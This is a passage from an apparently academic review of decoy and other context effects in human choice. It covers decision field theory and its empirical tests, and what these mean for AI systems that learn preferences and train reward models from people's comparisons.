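Designers of a system that learns moral preferences would need to know whether the effects also occur when other people's welfare is at stake. Hao and Lewis first tested this with 51 students. In a hurricane problem, one plan had a 40% chance of saving 25 people and another had a 30% chance of saving 33. The decoy was either a 40% chance of saving 22 people, which is worse than the first plan, or a 25% chance of saving 33, which is worse than the second. Each student saw both versions of ten such problems, in random order.

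Most answers were consistent. When students did switch between the main plans, 84% of the switches were to the plan the decoy was meant to favour if the decoy was worse than that plan on one attribute, and 76% if it was worse on both. The figure was 33% for control decoys, which were worse than both main plans and so should have favoured neither. The effect was at least as strong as in the gambles, although students might have treated the problems as arithmetic and paid little attention to the people involved.

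Hao and Lewis therefore wrote scenarios where many attributes were not numbers. In their second experiment, 475 people answered the two versions on separate days. In the third, 456 people answered both in one session, with unrelated problems mixed in. The table shows the percentage of switches that followed the decoy, for decoys that were worse on one attribute.

| Scenario | Trade-off | Second experiment | Third experiment |
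|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering an emergency drug | Speed against pollution | 68 | 89 |
| Unavoidable car accident | Type of injury against its probability | 79 | 62 |
| Rescue after a disaster | Number of lives against chance of success | 59 | 70 |
| Releasing a prisoner | Motive for the robbery against risk of reoffending | 63 | 54 |
| Releasing a prisoner | Motive for the robbery against age of the victim | 54 | 61 |
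| Buying a laptop | Price against treatment of workers | 43 | 93 |
| Buying boots | Price against treatment of workers | 24 | 82 |

The laptop and boots scenarios changed most. Hao and Lewis suspect that the prices in the second experiment were too similar, so people decided mainly on how the companies treated their workers. After the researchers increased the price differences, these scenarios produced some of the strongest effects. Whether a decoy works can therefore depend on details a designer might not think to check.

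The high percentages in the last column do not mean that most people switched. In the third experiment, 78% of the pairs of answers behind these figures were consistent, 10% followed the decoy and 5% went against it. People saw both versions in one session, so they may have remembered their first answer. In the second experiment, 22% followed the decoy and 15% went against it. For decoys that were worse on both attributes, 23% went each way, so there was no overall effect.

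Some decoys failed because people did not see them as inferior. In one scenario, one prisoner had robbed a child to buy medicine for his own sick child, and another had robbed a child to buy medicine for a sick parent. Hao and Lewis intended the second prisoner as a decoy for the first, because most people in an earlier survey found it more forgivable to steal for one's child. But someone who thinks the parent's needs come first would see the second prisoner as the better candidate for release. Hao and Lewis left two other scenarios out of the main analysis because so many people chose the decoy.

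Half the participants in the third experiment read an explanation of what it means for one option to dominate another and were told that some problems would include dominated options. This neither strengthened nor weakened the effect. The explanation may have made little impression because a long series of questions followed it, but the result does not support the idea that a simple warning would be enough to prevent the effect.

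### Reversals, other positions and other animals

Decoy effects also occur when people judge size, where the answer is a matter of fact and not preference. But when Spektor and colleagues arranged three rectangles in a triangle and asked people to pick the largest, the decoy reduced the target's share. Rath and colleagues suspected that the decoys in such experiments were too obviously smaller than both other rectangles. They repeated the task with similar rectangles and found no effect in either direction. The target received 50.1% of the choices that didn't go to the decoy. In another experiment they used star shapes, and people recognised the decoy as inferior to the target much more reliably than they recognised it as inferior to the competitor. The target's share in that experiment was 53.6%. This small effect supports the view that the decoy must seem clearly worse than one option and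 not the other.

Most experiments place decoys in a few standard positions. *A map of decoy influence in multialternative economic choice*, a version of work that Dumbalska and colleagues published in 2020, tests the whole range of positions. Participants first estimated the monthly rent of 250 houses from photographs. The researchers then gave the houses new rents and asked 189 of the participants to rank three at a time by value for money, with bonuses for accuracy. Each participant ranked at least 530 sets. In each set, two houses offered equally good value according to the participant's own estimates, and the third could be anything from cheap and attractive to expensive and unattractive.

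With decoys in the standard positions, the decoy and compromise effects each shifted preferences between the two main houses by about 3–5 points. There was no similarity effect on average. The map also showed the reverse of the decoy effect, in which a third house that was better than A made people rank A lower relative to B. A learner that corrects only for inferior options would miss this.

People with a strong decoy effect usually also had a strong compromise effect (a correlation of 0.72) and a weak or reversed similarity effect. A single rule that pushes each attribute's value away from the values of the other options could reproduce this pattern. Because people differ in these effects, an average over many people may describe few of them well, and a learner that corrected everyone by the same amount would correct some too much and others too little.

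According to Rath and colleagues, researchers have reported decoy effects in cats, monkeys and hummingbirds, as well as in frogs, honeybees and slime moulds. None of these organisms reads numbers or expects to explain its choices to others. So although the reasons that Simonson studied can strengthen the effect in people, they cannot be its only cause.

### What this means for the four views

For those who see the shifts as errors, the main difficulty is knowing how much to subtract. In the example of the flats, the decoy raised A's score by 0.46 relative to B's. Applied to the wine purchases, the same correction would turn an observed split of 52/48 into an inferred preference of 41/59 for the other wine, although customers were evenly divided. For the logos, it would turn the observed 46% into 35%, even further from the true figure of 55% without the decoy. A correction estimated in one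 setting can therefore do more harm in another than making no correction. The case for correcting is strongest where someone designs a short menu with clear numbers, because the effects there are large and a seller can exploit them.

People who compare a chatbot's answers usually see whole texts without numbers. The experiments with verbal descriptions suggest that decoy effects may be small in that setting, but those experiments were about shopping, so this is only a guess.

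If people form preferences as they choose, we should expect the effects to be fragile, because they would depend on how people see the options. But students in the first experiment gave the same answer with and without the decoy, two weeks apart, in 80% of cases. Memory may explain some of this consistency, but it is hard to believe that the menu creates most of people's preferences when removing an option usually leaves their choice unchanged. The view that people form preferences as they choose is more plausible for the minority of choices that are close.

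The results for frequent wine buyers fit the third view, that people use the menu to make up for what they don't know. They fit the other views almost as well, since experience could also reduce errors or settle a person's preferences. The third view can also explain why exact numbers produce the strongest effects. Numbers make it easy to see that A is better than D but leave it hard to compare A with B, which is when the comparison with D should help most.

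Hao and Lewis offer more evidence for the third view. In their replication of Wedell's experiment, people who followed the decoys more often also chose gambles with a higher average value. But inattention could produce this correlation even if the effect doesn't help people choose well. The two main gambles were worth almost the same, so people lost money mainly by choosing the decoys themselves. The researchers also counted a pair of answers as following the decoy only if neither answer was a decoy, so anyone who picked decoys through inattention would score low on both measures.

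A learner that keeps only the preferences that hold across menus must observe the same pair on different menus often enough to notice a conflict, but it doesn't have to predict when a decoy will work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 9 percentage points from an even split, it would need about 480 choices from each menu. For a shift of one point, it would need about 39,000. This approach is therefore practical for large shifts, which are also the ones that could change a decision. When the shift is small, the learner will usually miss the conflict and rank the pair anyway, but the error in its estimate will also be small.

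## How decision field theory explains the effects, and how it has fared in tests

Depending on the setting, a decoy can shift choices a lot, hardly at all or in the opposite direction to the one expected. A designer who wants a preference learner to predict these differences needs a theory of how one option influences the choice between two others. Decision field theory is one of the most developed candidates. Loreggia and colleagues built its version for menus of more than two options, multialternative decision field theory (MDFT), into their grid-crossing agent. In MDFT, adding an option doesn't change how a person evaluates the others, but it can still change which one they choose.

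### From two gambles to three cars

The theory began with choices between two gambles. In *Decision Field Theory*, Busemeyer and Townsend (1993) described a person thinking about one possible outcome, then another, with each thought moving their preference a little towards one of the gambles. Because attention wanders, the same person can choose differently on different occasions. Preferences also take time to build up, so the theory predicts the probability of each choice after a given period of deliberation and the average time a decision takes (Townsend and Busemeyer, *Decision Making*).

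*Multialternative Decision Field Theory* (Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend, 2001) extended the theory to larger menus, using the choice between three cars as an example. Roe and colleagues wanted a single explanation for the decoy, compromise and similarity effects, which earlier models had explained only in part. In Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects, for example, people pick an attribute, drop the options that do badly on it, and repeat until one is left. This produces the similarity effect but can never break regularity, so it cannot produce the decoy effect. Tversky and Simonson's formula can produce the decoy effect, but Roe and colleagues prove that it cannot produce the similarity effect, which is why the near-twin S helped flat A in the earlier calculation.

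### The two equations

MDFT consists of two equations, which the person's mind is supposed to run through again and again while deliberating:

V(t) = C M W(t) + ε(t)

P(t+1) = S P(t) + V(t+1)

The first part of decision field theory works out how good each option looks at a given moment, and the second adds this to the preferences built up so far. In *Learning preferences in an accumulation-to-threshold model of decision making*, Rahgooy, Venable and Busemeyer explain these parts using the example of a student choosing lunch.

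- M contains the student's score for each option on each attribute. For taste and health, the scores are 1 and 5 for salad, 5 and 1 for a burrito, and 2 and 3 for vegetable pasta.
- W(t) shows which attribute the student is thinking about at time t. It gives that attribute a weight of 1 and the others 0. Attention switches at random, with a fixed probability for each attribute.
- C compares each option with the average of the others. When the student thinks about taste, salad gets 1 − (5 + 2)/2 = −2.5, the burrito gets 5 − (1 + 2)/2 = 3.5, and pasta gets 2 − (1 + 5)/2 = −1.
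- ε(t) is random noise, which can stand for passing thoughts about less important attributes.
- V(t) is the result, a list of momentary advantages and disadvantages called valences.
- P(t) is the list of preferences at time t. In a new choice, these all start at zero.
- S is the feedback matrix. It determines how much of each preference carries over to the next step and how strongly the options inhibit one another.

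(Rahgooy and colleagues print valences that work out at −3, 1 and −2, because the brackets are in the wrong place. Glazier and colleagues use the same example and set out the sums correctly.)

S is what makes the model unusual. Its entries are

Sᵢⱼ = δᵢⱼ − φ₂ exp(−φ₁Dᵢⱼ²),

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same option and 0 otherwise. The distance of an option from itself is zero, so each preference keeps a fraction 1 − φ₂ of its strength from one step to the next. Between different options the entry is negative, and it is larger for options that are close together. This is lateral inhibition, an idea that Roe and colleagues took from models of perception, where it helps to explain why edges look sharper than they are.

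The distance D depends on how the options differ. If one option scores x points more than another on the first attribute and y points more on the second, then

D = [b(x + y)² + (x − y)²] / 2.

The term x + y is large when one option is better overall, while x − y is large when each option is better on a different attribute. When b is above 1, a difference in overall quality counts for more than a trade-off of the same size.

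Deliberation ends either when time runs out, in which case the person takes whichever option is ahead, or as soon as the preference for one option reaches a threshold.

### A decoy worked by hand

Suppose a tenant scores the flats for space and commute as shown below, and thinks about each attribute half the time.

| Flat | Score for space | Score for commute | Valence when thinking about space | Valence when thinking about commute | Average valence |
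|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.75 | 0.375 |
| B | 1 | 5 | −3.5 | 4.25 | 0.375 |
| D | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | −2.5 | −0.75 |

A and B have the same average valence, so valence alone doesn't favour A. We can calculate the inhibition using the settings from the lunch example, b = 10, φ₁ = 0.01 and φ₂ = 0.1. A beats D by 1 point on space and 0.5 on commute, so the distance between them is [10 × 1.5² + 0.5²]/2 = 11.375, and the inhibition is 0.1 × exp(−0.01 × 11.375²) = 0.0274. B is so far from A and D that the inhibition between it and either of them is practically zero. Each flat keeps 90% of its preference from one step to the next.

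A's preference therefore changes as follows:

A(t+1) = 0.9 A(t) − 0.0274 D(t) + A's valence.

The decoy, D, is usually at a disadvantage, so its preference becomes negative. Subtracting this negative value raises the preference for A. The preference for B doesn't rise in this way because B is too far from D. The table shows the average preferences as deliberation continues.

| Step | A | B | D | A's lead over B |
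|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | −3.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.4 | −5.2 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 3.3 | −7.4 | 1.4 |
| Long run | 6.3 | 3.8 | −9.2 | 2.5 |

Each flat's long-run figure is the value at which its gain at every step equals its loss. For B, 0.1 × B = 0.375, so B = 3.75. For A, 0.1 × A = 0.375 + 0.0274 × 9.2, so A is about 6.3. Without inhibition, A and B would both settle at 3.75 and D at −7.5, and the decoy effect would disappear.

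These are averages, and each choice depends on where the tenant's attention goes. If attention switches at random and there is no other noise, the tenant chooses A about 57% of the time, compared with 50% when D is absent. Roe and colleagues used different settings and got a larger shift, from 50% to 69%.

### Where the decoy has to be

The effect in this example is very sensitive to D's position. If we move D halfway towards A, to scores of 4.5 and 0.75, the inhibition rises to 0.092 and a tenant who deliberates for long enough will almost always choose A. If we move D twice as far away, to 3 and 0, the inhibition disappears and the probability of choosing A returns to 50%. A worse decoy has a more negative preference, but less of it is passed on to A, and with these settings the loss of inhibition matters much more.

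The effect of real decoys does not seem to change so abruptly with distance. Huber and colleagues found that decoys much worse on quality worked as well as those only a little worse, but Roe and colleagues cite work by Heath and Chatterjee and by Wedell in which the effect faded as the decoy moved away. The settings here come from a textbook-style illustration and nobody fitted them to human choices, so a function in which inhibition falls more gradually with distance might match both results. A designer would have to estimate how quickly inhibition falls before using the theory to forecast a new decoy's effect.

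The theory can also explain why Huber and colleagues' higher-priced decoys were the weakest. A $2.20 decoy for the $1.80 beer is closer to the $2.60 competitor than the lower-quality decoys are, so it also helps the competitor somewhat. Roe and colleagues reproduced the difference by setting the inhibition between decoy and competitor at 0.02 for the higher-priced decoys and 0.003 for the lower-quality ones. They chose these values knowing the result, so the match shows only that the theory can accommodate it.

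### How a near-twin hurts and a middle option gains

The theory can explain the similarity effect without inhibition. While a tenant thinks about space, A and its near-twin S look good and B looks bad. While the tenant thinks about commuting, the reverse is true. Tenants who have thought mostly about space therefore split their choices between A and S, while those who have thought mostly about commuting choose B. The same process explains why the car keeps its half of the travellers when a red bus joins the blue one.

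Inhibition works against this effect, because an option very similar to A increases preference for A when it falls behind, just as a decoy does. The result depends on how often the third option falls behind. Roe and colleagues showed this with a car, A, that people chose over B 55% of the time. They added a third car of slightly better quality than A, then lowered its economy score in steps.

| Third car's economy score (A scores 1) | Choose A (%) | Choose B (%) | Choose third car (%) |
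|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 33 | 43 | 24 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 42 | 8 |
| 0.65 | 57 | 40 | 3 |
| 0.55 | 61 | 38 | 1 |

In the top row, the third car is a serious rival to A and takes most of its choices from A. In the bottom row, hardly anyone wants the third car, and people choose A more often than they did without it. Huber and Puto found the same pattern in 1983 when they gradually made an inferior option more competitive. The model therefore explains how D and S can have opposite effects even though they are so alike.

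The compromise effect is harder to produce. Suppose the tenant scores the extreme flat C at 9 for space and −3 for commute, which makes A the exact average of B and C on both attributes. A's valence is then always zero. As attention shifts, the preferences for B and C move in opposite directions, so their inhibition of A cancels out. A's preference stays at zero, and either B or C is always preferred to it. If attention switching were the only source of variation, nobody would choose A, the middle flat.

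Noise changes this because A now rises and falls on its own, and when it rises, it pushes down both of its neighbours. When C rises, it pushes down A but has almost no effect on B, which is too far away. So if A is beating one extreme, it is probably beating the other too, while an extreme that beats A may still lose to the opposite extreme. In one of Roe and colleagues' simulations, choices split evenly on every pair, but when all three options were available, 48% went to the middle option and 27% and 25% to the other two.

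The three effects therefore depend differently on noise and inhibition. The similarity effect is strongest with little of either, whereas the compromise effect is stronger with more of both and the decoy effect needs inhibition. Roe and colleagues tried 22 levels each of noise and inhibition and found large regions of settings where all three effects occurred. They also derived the prediction that people who show strong decoy and compromise effects should show a weak similarity effect.

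### An effect with only two options on the menu

The same shifts in attention also affect learners trained only on choices between pairs. In Roe and colleagues' example, car A scores 1 for economy and 3 for quality, while car B scores 3 and 1. If each is compared separately with a car T that scores 2.5 for economy and 1.1 for quality, the model predicts that people will choose B over T 99% of the time but A over T only 77% of the time, although they slightly prefer A to B.

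The reason is that T is nearly the same as B but worse on economy, so B looks better or about equal whichever attribute comes to mind. Whether A or T looks better depends on the attribute, so the choice between them is left more to chance. Barbara Mellers and Karen Biagini found reversals of this kind in people's choices in 1994. The Bradley–Terry model rules them out, because if A has a higher score than B, A must also beat T more often than B does. If annotators mostly saw B next to close but inferior alternatives, a reward model trained on their comparisons would tend to overrate B relative to A.

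### More time, larger effects

MDFT predicts that time pressure will weaken the decoy and compromise effects, because inhibition takes time to build up. In the worked example, A has no lead over B after one step and only a small one after five. The similarity effect should stay about the same, because it comes from where attention goes rather than from accumulated inhibition.

When Roe and colleagues made this prediction, they had only indirect evidence for it. Wedell had found that people who took longer showed larger decoy effects. Students in Simonson's study took longer when they expected scrutiny, and they also showed a larger decoy effect. Their compromise effect was not clearly larger, though under the theory it should have grown too.

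Pettibone's later experiment with time limits gave the predicted result. This is stronger evidence for MDFT than for Howes and colleagues' explanation of the same finding, because Roe and colleagues published the prediction about a decade earlier and could not have derived the opposite from their model. A simpler explanation, which they mention themselves, is that people in a hurry may guess, which would shrink any effect. Testing the similarity effect under time pressure could distinguish MDFT from guessing, since guessing should weaken the effect and MDFT predicts that time pressure should not.

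It is less certain that the model's steps correspond to anything in real time. In a talk on fitting the theory to choices, Hancock reported only a weak correlation between how long people took to choose and the number of steps in the fitted model. The number of steps had much the same effect as the scale parameter in an ordinary logit model, which sets how consistent the choices are. A designer should therefore be careful about taking many steps as a sign of long deliberation.

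Roe and colleagues also adapted the theory to long menus by adding a lower threshold at which people discard an option. They set this threshold closer to zero for larger menus. With 12 options and 12 attributes, their simulated choosers discarded eight options on average after considering two attributes, and looked at only 25% of the information, compared with 89% when there were two options. This resembles how people search in experiments. Early discarding may also help explain why context effects were so small in the wine purchases, because a product that shoppers discard at once has little time to make similar products more attractive.

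### Tests against standard models

For more than a decade, researchers mostly showed that MDFT could produce the effects with settings they had chosen, which left open whether it predicts real choices better than simpler models do. *Rigorously Testing Multialternative Decision Field Theory Against Random Utility Models* (Berkowitsch, Scheibehenne and Rieskamp, 2014) compared it with logit and probit models. Both models give each option a value that does not depend on the menu and add random error. The logit model is equivalent to Luce's rule, and the probit model uses normally distributed errors.

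To make MDFT easier to fit, Berkowitsch and colleagues assumed that people deliberate until their preferences settle. This removes the need to simulate every decision step by step, but it also means their version makes no predictions about deliberation time.

In the first study, 30 students chose among digital cameras with five attributes. The menus were random, except that none included a dominated camera. MDFT fitted the choices of 22 students best, but it also has more adjustable parameters. After a standard penalty for the extra parameters, the logit model scored best for 25 students, the probit model for four and MDFT for one.

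The researchers then picked 72 new menus on which the fitted models' predictions differed most and gave them to another 30 students. MDFT correctly predicted the most popular camera in 82% of these menus, the probit model in 81% and the logit model in 75%. The predicted probabilities from MDFT and the probit model were about equally accurate, while those from the logit model were worse than random guessing because its wrong predictions were too confident. So on ordinary menus, MDFT's added complexity brought little benefit over a probit model.

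The second study was designed to produce context effects. For pairs of products such as racing bikes and printers, 48 students first filled in a missing figure, such as a price, to make the two equally attractive. Some days later, they saw each pair with a third product positioned to create one of the three effects. Among choices between the original two products, the target received 63% with a decoy, 58% when it was the middle option and 54% in the similarity menus; 50% would mean no effect. The similarity result was uncertain, partly because rounding had spoiled half of those menus.

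This time MDFT was the best model for 31 of the 48 students after the penalty for complexity, compared with 12 for logit and five for probit. It was also the best, by a modest margin, at predicting choices that the researchers had held back from fitting. On these, it gave the product the student actually chose an average probability of about 42%, against 38% for logit and 33% for random guessing. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the reported scores.)

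The models that decision field theory outperformed cannot produce a decoy effect. Berkowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler model with only a decoy effect might have done as well, since that effect was the strongest. The logit model with one extra term from the first view would have been a natural comparison. For a designer who needs to predict choices from short menus with known decoys, this test gives no evidence that the full theory is worth the added complexity.

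Differences between the students provide a more specific test. As Roe and colleagues had predicted, students with a strong decoy effect tended to have a strong compromise effect (a correlation of 0.49) and a weak similarity effect (−0.53). The compromise and similarity effects were also negatively correlated (−0.58). This pattern agrees with the theory in general, but when Berkowitsch and colleagues used their fitted version to predict each student's choices, it reproduced only the two negative correlations. The predicted correlation between the decoy and compromise effects was 0.02.

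### Stability and dominance

In 2010, Usher, Tsetsos and Chater debated with Hotaling, Busemeyer and Li whether MDFT reliably explains preference reversals. One issue was that the model can become unstable and sometimes favour an option that is worse in every respect.

Roe and colleagues' own simulations show how this can happen. When they compared types of decoy, they set each preference to retain 95% of its strength at each step and set the inhibition between the target and its decoy at 0.09. Before any new valences come in, each step therefore multiplies the gap between the two by 0.95 + 0.09 = 1.04, so any existing gap widens. Usually it grows in the target's favour, but if the decoy gets far enough ahead by chance, its lead can grow too.

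Hotaling and colleagues replied that MDFT behaves better when people choose the first option to reach a threshold, because the process then ends. In *Postscript*, Usher, Tsetsos and Chater (2010) accepted that this makes the model more stable and less likely to favour dominated options, and that the model captures most existing data on preference reversals. The two groups still disagreed about the mechanism, which new experiments would have to settle.

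The reply does not apply to every use of the model. Berkowitsch and colleagues' version has no threshold, so they had to exclude unstable settings. An assistant that used MDFT to choose for a tenant would need a similar safeguard, or it might occasionally rent D when A was available.

### Other models of the same process

Several rival theories also describe deliberation step by step but attribute the effects to different causes. *Theories of Context Effects in Multialternative, Multiattribute Choice* reviews these models and finds that most give attention some role.

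Usher and James McClelland applied the leaky competing accumulator to such choices in 2004. In this model, the decoy and compromise effects come from loss aversion. People compare the options attribute by attribute and give disadvantages more weight than advantages. A has no disadvantage against D, but B is smaller than D, so the comparison counts more against B. Preferences cannot fall below zero in this model, so a poor option has no negative preference to pass on to its neighbour. Berkowitsch and colleagues point out that the model also predicts the correlations that Roe and colleagues derived, because one mechanism causes both the decoy and compromise effects, while the similarity effect is strongest without it. Those correlations therefore do not favour MDFT over the leaky competing accumulator.

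Jennifer Trueblood, Scott Brown and Andrew Heathcote proposed an alternative to MDFT in 2014, the multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator. In this model, the menu determines how fast support for each option grows, the options do not inhibit one another, and the first to reach a threshold is chosen. Tsetsos, Chater and Usher (2015), in *Examining the mechanisms underlying contextual preference reversal*, object that the model depends on a "fine balance" between two opposing influences, so small changes to the options can disturb its predictions. The worked decoy example suggests that MDFT can have a similar weakness.

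Noguchi and Stewart's decision by sampling is a simpler model. It assumes that people repeatedly compare two options on one attribute and count which wins, ignoring the margin. They compare similar options more often, so A, which resembles the decoy D, gains more wins against D than B does.

These models can all produce the three effects, so we need another way to choose between them. Turner, Schley and colleagues (2018) argue in *Competing theories of multialternative, multiattribute preferential choice* that researchers should judge the models by how well they fit data, balanced against their complexity, and not by mathematical convenience. They also note that researchers had rarely tested the models this way, which is a fair criticism of much of the early work on MDFT.

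How a designer would remove the decoy effect depends on the model. It could involve switching off the inhibition between similar options or, under another theory, treating losses and gains alike. Treating losses and gains alike would also affect choices without decoys.

### What in the model is the person's value?

In MDFT, the scores in M and the probabilities of attending to each attribute stay the same when D appears. For someone who sees the shifts as errors, these scores and probabilities are the obvious candidates for the tenant's values. A and B both have an average score of 3, D has 2.25, and the lead that A gains from D is a by-product of deliberation. A designer could estimate the scores and attention probabilities, then set the inhibition between options to zero. This would remove the decoy and compromise effects but leave the similarity effect. That result roughly fits the first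 view, because people who switch from A to a slightly better S have made no mistake.

The prediction about time is a problem for this reading. Thaler and Sunstein's standard is what a person would choose with full attention and unlimited cognitive ability. If MDFT is right, further deliberation by the same process strengthens the decoy effect, so giving tenants longer to think will not reveal the preference they would have had without D. The designer needs another reason to remove inhibition, for instance that D is irrelevant to a choice between A and B.

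Someone who holds the second view can point out that the tenant never calculates the average score of 3. In the model, every preference starts at zero, and the tenant forms a preference between the flats by thinking about space, then commuting, then space again. The fixed scores describe how the tenant sees each flat's size and commute, which are ingredients of a preference, and the attention probabilities describe what comes to mind. Showing that how often the tenant thinks about something measures how much it matters to them would take a further argument. An advertisement that keeps mentioning floor space could make tenants think about it more often without making them care about it more.

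Both readings depend on Roe and colleagues' assumption that adding D does not change the scores or attention probabilities, and the tests did not examine this assumption. In Bordalo and colleagues' model, by contrast, the menu changes how much weight shoppers give each attribute. Berkowitsch and colleagues showed that MDFT predicts some choices better than models without context effects, but that is not evidence that the underlying evaluations are stable. Even if they are stable, a learner would have to recover them from choices.

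The second study by Berkowitsch and colleagues suggests that the choice of model can affect how much people appear to value each attribute. With the random camera menus, MDFT and the logit model assigned nearly the same weights to the attributes, with an average correlation of 0.94. On the menus designed to create context effects, the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.39. The two models' estimates of what the same students cared about therefore differed most on the menus where a learner would most need accurate estimates.

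MDFT also differs from the view that people use the menu as information. Its inhibition depends on how close D is to A, not on how D got onto the list. If the decoy effect is a sensible inference, a tenant who learns that the agent planted D should ignore it, but MDFT gives no reason for the effect to shrink unless the tenant stops considering D. Hao and Lewis found that explaining dominated options to participants made no difference to their choices, which fits MDFT slightly better. But the explanation didn't cover who had put the options there, so a fairer test would tell some people that a seller had added the decoy and others that it was there by chance.

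## Can a learner tell value from error?

In decision field theory, a decoy changes which flat a tenant picks without changing how the tenant scores either flat. In other theories, the decoy changes the weights that go into the scores. A designer who wants to keep what the tenant values and remove the error has to know which account is right, but often has only a record of which flats were offered and which were chosen.

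### Two explanations of the same choices

The table shows invented shares for three menus. D is the decoy for flat A, and E for flat B. The last three columns use the same scale as the Bradley–Terry scores.

| Menu | Choose A | Choose B | Choose decoy | Stable values: A's lead in value | Stable values: push from the decoy | Menu-dependent values: A's lead in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 50 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
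| A, B and D | 60 | 38 | 2 | 0 | 0.46 towards A | 0.46 |
| A, B and E | 38 | 60 | 2 | 0 | 0.46 towards B | −0.46 |

In the first explanation, tenants always value A and B equally, and a decoy biases them towards the flat that beats it. In the second, a flat is worth 0.46 more to a tenant when it beats another flat on the list, and there is no bias. Both explanations fit every share exactly, but they differ on what is good for the tenant. Suppose D is on the list, B is $30 a month cheaper than A, and each $10 of rent counts for 0.1, as before. The tenant is then better off with B on the first explanation and with A on the second, because the 0.46 A gains from beating D exceeds B's 0.30 rent advantage by 0.16.

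*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that this problem is general. It describes a person as a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and simply list what the person does. More observation doesn't help, since the result already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

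A learner that guesses the wrong reward function could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a system does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible. Every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, so the learner cannot rule out the one that makes its loss this large.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

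When two explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. They show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person values nothing, and the planner produces the behaviour regardless.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
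- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation that fits must generate the person's behaviour, so a small addition turns a program for the explanation into a program for the behaviour. The shortest program for the behaviour therefore can't be much longer than the shortest explanation that fits. Each absurd explanation needs only that behaviour program and a few extra lines, so it can't be much longer than the shortest explanation either.

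Every sensible explanation also has a reversed version. We can take the correct account of someone's values and biases, flip the sign of every value, and have the planner flip them back. The behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. In the table's example, the reversed version would be that tenants want the decoys most and keep failing to choose them, so an assistant that accepted it would book D.

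Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any reasonable account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle what counts as irrational, which people disagree about and sometimes change their minds about. This claim about complexity is a conjecture and may be false, because the shortest way to describe what someone does may be to describe what they want and how they go wrong. The reasonable account would then be about as simple as the absurd ones, but its reversed version would be too, and a learner still could not use simplicity to choose between them.

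We can see the difficulty in the table's two explanations without any theory of complexity. Both can use the same formula, which adds 0.46 to a flat that beats another flat on the list, and they differ only in whether we call the 0.46 a bias or a value.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about values and rationality, which nobody can deduce from behaviour alone. They think people already share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. The first view makes such an assumption when it claims that A's being better than D is no reason to value A more than B. This assumption is plausible, and the theorem doesn't count against it. But designers who rely on it have to defend it directly, not by pointing to how well their model fits the choices.

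### What two-way comparisons leave out

Some shifts come from differences in taste, not bias, and here better data can help. Suppose the average person in each of two towns likes flat A, flat B and A's near-twin S equally. In the first town, liking one flat has nothing to do with liking another. In the second, people who like A nearly always like S too. If utilities follow a normal distribution, every pair of flats splits 50/50 in both towns, so no number of two-way comparisons can distinguish the towns.

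The towns do differ when people pick the best of all three. In the first town, each flat gets a third of the choices. In the second, where the utilities of A and S have a correlation of 0.9, B gets 45% and A and S get 27.5% each. This nearly matches the similarity effect in the earlier example, even though everyone in the town has stable values and makes no mistakes.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that this problem doesn't depend on equal averages. For any three or more options with normally distributed utilities, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce the same results for every pair. Best-of-three choices leave only one combination, apart from changes that affect no choice, such as adding the same amount to every utility. They work because they reveal how often each full ranking occurs:

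P(i above j above k) = P(j beats k) − P(j is the best of the three).

This is true because whenever j beats k, either i ranks above both or j is the best of the three. Developers who train reward models usually reduce each choice to pairs, so they discard this information even when they have collected it.

The researchers first tested their method on synthetic data. Each model was given a simulated person's ranking of four options and predicted which of two others the person would prefer. When all the options had the same average utility but their utilities were strongly correlated, the model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. A model that follows Luce's rule scored 50%, as did a model with correlated utilities trained only on pairs. When average utilities varied, training on pairs worked as well as training on threes (both 95%, against 79% for Luce's rule). Training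 on pairs can therefore produce good predictions even when pairs don't determine the correlations.

The gains were much smaller on real data, which covered sushi, jokes and films. On a set of sushi rankings, the only data set in which every person ranked every option, the best-of-three model was right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for Luce's rule and 65% for the model trained on pairs. On the film ratings, the best-of-three model was never more than a percentage point better than Luce's rule, though it beat the model trained on pairs by one to five points. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call the improvement over Luce's rule "modest" and explain that differences in average popularity dominate these data.

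Correlations mattered more for a different task, designing a menu with only two kinds of sushi. The model based on Luce's rule produced a menu with two kinds of tuna, which mostly appeal to the same people. The best-of-three model's menu paired one kind of tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion and tends to appeal to people who are less keen on tuna, so more people had their favourite on the menu.

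This approach cannot handle the decoy effect in the table. Each person in the model has fixed utilities, so the model obeys regularity, and adding D can never raise A's share from 50% to 60%. Its guarantees for limited data also assume that all six rankings of any three options occur reasonably often, but hardly anyone ranks D above A. Best-of-three data can stop a learner from mistaking a mixture of tastes for a bias, but modeling decoys requires a theory of how they work.

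### Learners that expect context effects

De Peuter and colleagues built such a learner from Howes and colleagues' model, in which people combine rough estimates of value with simple comparisons between attributes. The original model is too slow to use directly because the learner would have to consider every estimate and comparison that a person might have made. The researchers therefore trained two neural networks on simulated choosers. The first predicts what each option would seem worth to someone with given estimates and comparisons. The second predicts how often a person with given values and noise levels will choose each option. The learner then searches for the values and noise levels that best explain the real choices. On sets of three gambles, the first network ranked the options in the same order as the original method 92% of the time.

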